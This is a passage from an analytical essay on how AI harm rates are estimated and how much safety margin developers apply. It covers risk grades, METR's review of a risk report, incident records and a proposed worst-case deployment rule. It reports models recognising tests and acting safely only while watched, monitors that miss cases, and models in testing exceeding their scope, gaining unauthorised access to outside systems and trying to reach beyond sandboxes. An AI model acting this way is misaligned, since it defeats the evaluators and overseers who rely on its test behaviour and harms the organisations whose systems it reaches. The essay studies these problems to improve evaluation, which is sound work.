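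Selecting on test scores can therefore make the error larger. Suppose candidate A has a true harm rate of 5% and never recognises a test, while B has a true rate of 20% but behaves safely in 90% of the test cases where it would otherwise do harm. Their measured rates are 5% and 2%, so a buyer picks B. More test scenarios of the same kind would make the buyer more confident in the wrong choice. A robust method that builds its uncertainty set from past errors would also fail if new models are better at recognising tests than old ones.

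### Risk grades and METR's review

Anthropic usually states its overall conclusions in words. In June 2026, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the model's alignment risk "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. By August, Anthropic had raised its grade for the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low", which it attributed to its greater uncertainty. A worst-case rule would also assign a higher risk when uncertainty grows, but it would specify how much extra uncertainty is enough to change the grade.

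Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the August conclusion on a chain of claims, each graded in words. One claim is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely" to exist without Anthropic knowing about it. Four arguments support this claim, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the models in question, and Anthropic's tests of their alignment.

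The more errors four arguments share, the less they add to one another. Suppose each has a 20% chance of wrongly reassuring Anthropic when a model is misaligned. The chance that all four do so is 0.16% if they fail independently and 20% if they always fail together. A model's recognition that it is being tested could weaken more than one of the arguments, since experience with earlier models also came partly from tests. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that such recognition may be more common than it believes.

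METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

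METR's agreement and its doubt are compatible. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and the methods would give a grade of "low" in 95% of cases where the risk is low. If the methods would also give that grade in 80% of cases where the risk is high, reading the report lowers the reader's estimate only to 8.6%. If they would give it in just 10% of those cases, the estimate falls to 1.2%. A reader can therefore agree with the grade for other reasons and still learn little from the tests behind it.

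Because METR's agreement rests mostly on limited capabilities, it may not carry over to stronger models. Capability estimates are uncertain too. One sign Anthropic looks for is a sustained doubling, due to AI, in the pace of its model development. Anthropic found no such doubling when it released Opus 5.5 in September. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3.

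If the dividing line is a speed-up of two, METR's central estimate falls just below it and its upper figure well above, so a rule based on the central estimate and a worst-case rule would give opposite answers. The speed-up is only part of the test, and Anthropic also judges that Opus 5.5 is far from replacing its researchers. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research. He describes such risk assessments as ultimately "a function of vibes", though ones that usually lead to good decisions.

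The biology tests leave a similar gap. In one exercise, expert teams used Mythos 5.2 to write reports, and graders gave none of them more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model didn't cross the threshold for biological weapons, but asks what score would have counted as crossing it.

### The missing record of realised harm

A record of the harm AI systems have caused could show how wrong their past safety scores were. Developers and evaluators have begun to publish reports of incidents, but mostly from their own testing.

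In AISI's test of Mythos 5, the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and its cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the 95% range for this rate is about 11% to 35%. The rate applies to hacking exercises under those conditions, so a company that uses the model to summarise documents can't infer its own harm rate from it.

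Even a thorough search can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The evaluation instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth only after noticing that the scan had left out a set of transcripts from runs with internet access.

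Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is good evidence that obvious cases are rare, but the review could have missed a kind of incident that Claude tends to overlook. Four in 481 million is also not a harm rate, because many of the transcripts gave the model no opportunity to do this kind of harm.

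Monitoring of ordinary use has the same limits. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions contained one type of unwanted action, aimed at finishing the user's task. At that rate, a million completions could contain up to 100 such actions, and more if the monitor missed some. Because monitors can miss cases, AISI treats its counts of models cheating in tests as lower bounds, even after checking its monitor against cases that people had identified.

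None of these records pairs a harm rate measured before release with the actual rate after release on the same kind of work. Investors can tune the radius of an uncertainty set because they have thousands of pairs of predicted and realised returns. With a few dozen pairs of harm rates, an AI buyer could at least see whether the pre-release rates were usually too low, and by how much.

### Safety margins in rules and frameworks

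Developers can sign the European Union's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models. A signatory has to set criteria for accepting each serious risk, apply them with a safety margin, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable.

The margin has to suit the risk and allow for three sources of uncertainty. The risk itself may change, for example because a model's capabilities improve after the assessment. The assessment may be wrong, perhaps because the tests failed to reveal everything the model can do. People may also get around the safeguards. The Code also mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments, which is the information a buyer would need to choose a radius.

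The Code doesn't specify a size or formula for the margin, and it lets developers express risk estimates in numbers or words. When the estimate is a number, the margin has the same effect as enlarging the radius of a norm ball, because for a single system the ball just lowers the acceptance threshold.

However, an enlarged radius comes with a stated guarantee that the harm rate stays within the threshold for every error up to that radius, so an outsider can ask whether larger errors are plausible. The Code's margin covers more, including changes after release and failing safeguards, but a developer can meet the requirement without saying how large an error the margin would withstand. When the risk estimate is a word such as "moderate", there is no number to apply the margin to.

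A limited search of developers' system cards, safety frameworks and risk reports found no numerical margin for error in a harm rate. In the nearest example, which concerns safeguards, Anthropic chose a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) for Opus 5.5 while it worked to reduce false alarms in the classifiers that block dangerous requests. The summary of the system card doesn't include the margin's size.

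Making classifiers more cautious to keep that margin also blocks more harmless requests. Better measurement can reduce this overblocking. In early testing, the classifiers on Fable 5.2, the widely available version of Mythos 5.2, blocked about 55% fewer requests than those on its predecessor, and Pogorelec notes that Anthropic considers them as robust as before. If so, the company became less restrictive without accepting more risk.

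### Arguments over a formal worst-case rule

A formal rule would commit the developer or buyer in advance to something like

deploy only if m + κσ + r ≤ T

where m is the measured harm rate, σ its standard error, κ the number of standard errors to guard against, r an allowance for bias, and T the acceptance threshold.

The main advantage of a fixed numerical rule is that critics can dispute a particular number. METR might accept Anthropic's σ but argue that r is too small to account for models recognising that they are being tested. That is more useful than arguing over whether "low" is the right word. A fixed rule also treats successive models alike. Without one, a developer can decide how much caution is enough after seeing the score, when it already has a commercial incentive to release the model.

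A rule would also penalise poor measurement. Suppose the measured rate is 3%, the threshold is 4%, κ is 2 and there is no allowance for bias. The worst-case rate is 6.4% after 100 tasks, 4.1% after 1,000 and 3.3% after 10,000, so the developer has to run more than 1,000 tasks before it can release the model. If r shrinks only when people audit the grader or test the model under realistic conditions, the developer has a reason to fund that work too. In *Flying blind into the AI age*, Osborne and Barez (2026) call for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI, and a rule of this kind would give developers a commercial reason to build them.

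The objection that r is arbitrary is hard to answer directly because, although sampling theory supplies σ and human labels can supply part of r, nobody has a sound basis for bounding the effect of test recognition. Verbal grades hide an equally arbitrary allowance, which is a reason to disclose the allowance but not to trust it. A better reply is to report how large an error would change the decision, as Ben-Haim recommends. In the sandbox example, recognition would have to prevent 92% of Mythos 5.2's harm to cancel its advantage over Mythos 5. Readers can then judge whether such an effect is plausible without agreeing on a radius.

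A formula can also give false precision. The 5.4% in the table of recognition effects looks as exact as the measured 3.1%, although it comes from applying one test's awareness rate to another test. Ranges help, but people tend to quote the single figure. A developer could avoid some of this by applying the formula only to sampling error and audited grader error, and reporting a break-even value for everything else.

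Under strict assumptions, a buyer may have to reject every system. If recognition could hide 96% of a model's harm, the buyer would have to multiply every measured rate by 25. A model with no harmful results in 1,700 independent scenarios has a 95% upper limit of about 0.176% on its harm rate. Multiplying by 25 raises that limit to 4.4%, so the model would fail a 4% threshold.

Supporters could reply that this is the right answer when a test has so little power. But rejecting a new model can also do harm if people keep using an older, less safe one, so the rule should compare the new model with whatever they would use otherwise. Deployment conditions matter too. 杨 reports that instructions describing the sandbox and its limits cut attempts to reach outside it by 68% to 96%. Adding a tool for reporting weaknesses and a check on actions before they run reduced unjustified use to 0% for five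 models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. The newest models had rates of 0.6% to 1.6% without these measures, so in this test the safeguards mattered more than the choice of model.

Developers also release the same model under different conditions. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, but when Fable's classifiers block a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older Claude model answers instead. Organisations can apply for access to Mythos, which has looser safeguards. A useful rule would have to assess these arrangements separately, because each has its own harm rate.

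The last objection is that developers will train models to pass any published test. Anthropic already uses Siren both to assess new models and to decide what to fix. O'Rahilly and Kaviani describe using it to tune a system that checks agents' actions before they run. Improvements on the same scenarios could overstate improvements elsewhere, and a rule with a sharp cut-off would strengthen the incentive to train for the test.

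The rule would also reward repeated testing. Suppose it adds two standard errors to the harm rate measured in a 1,000-task test, and a model's true harm rate is 4%, exactly at the threshold. The model would pass about 4% of the time, but a developer that ran ten independent tests and reported only the best would pass about a third of the time. Fixing the number of tests in advance and disclosing every result would prevent this, and outside evaluators could keep some scenarios secret. A model may still recognise a secret test, so the evaluators would also have to check whether its behaviour changes when it does.
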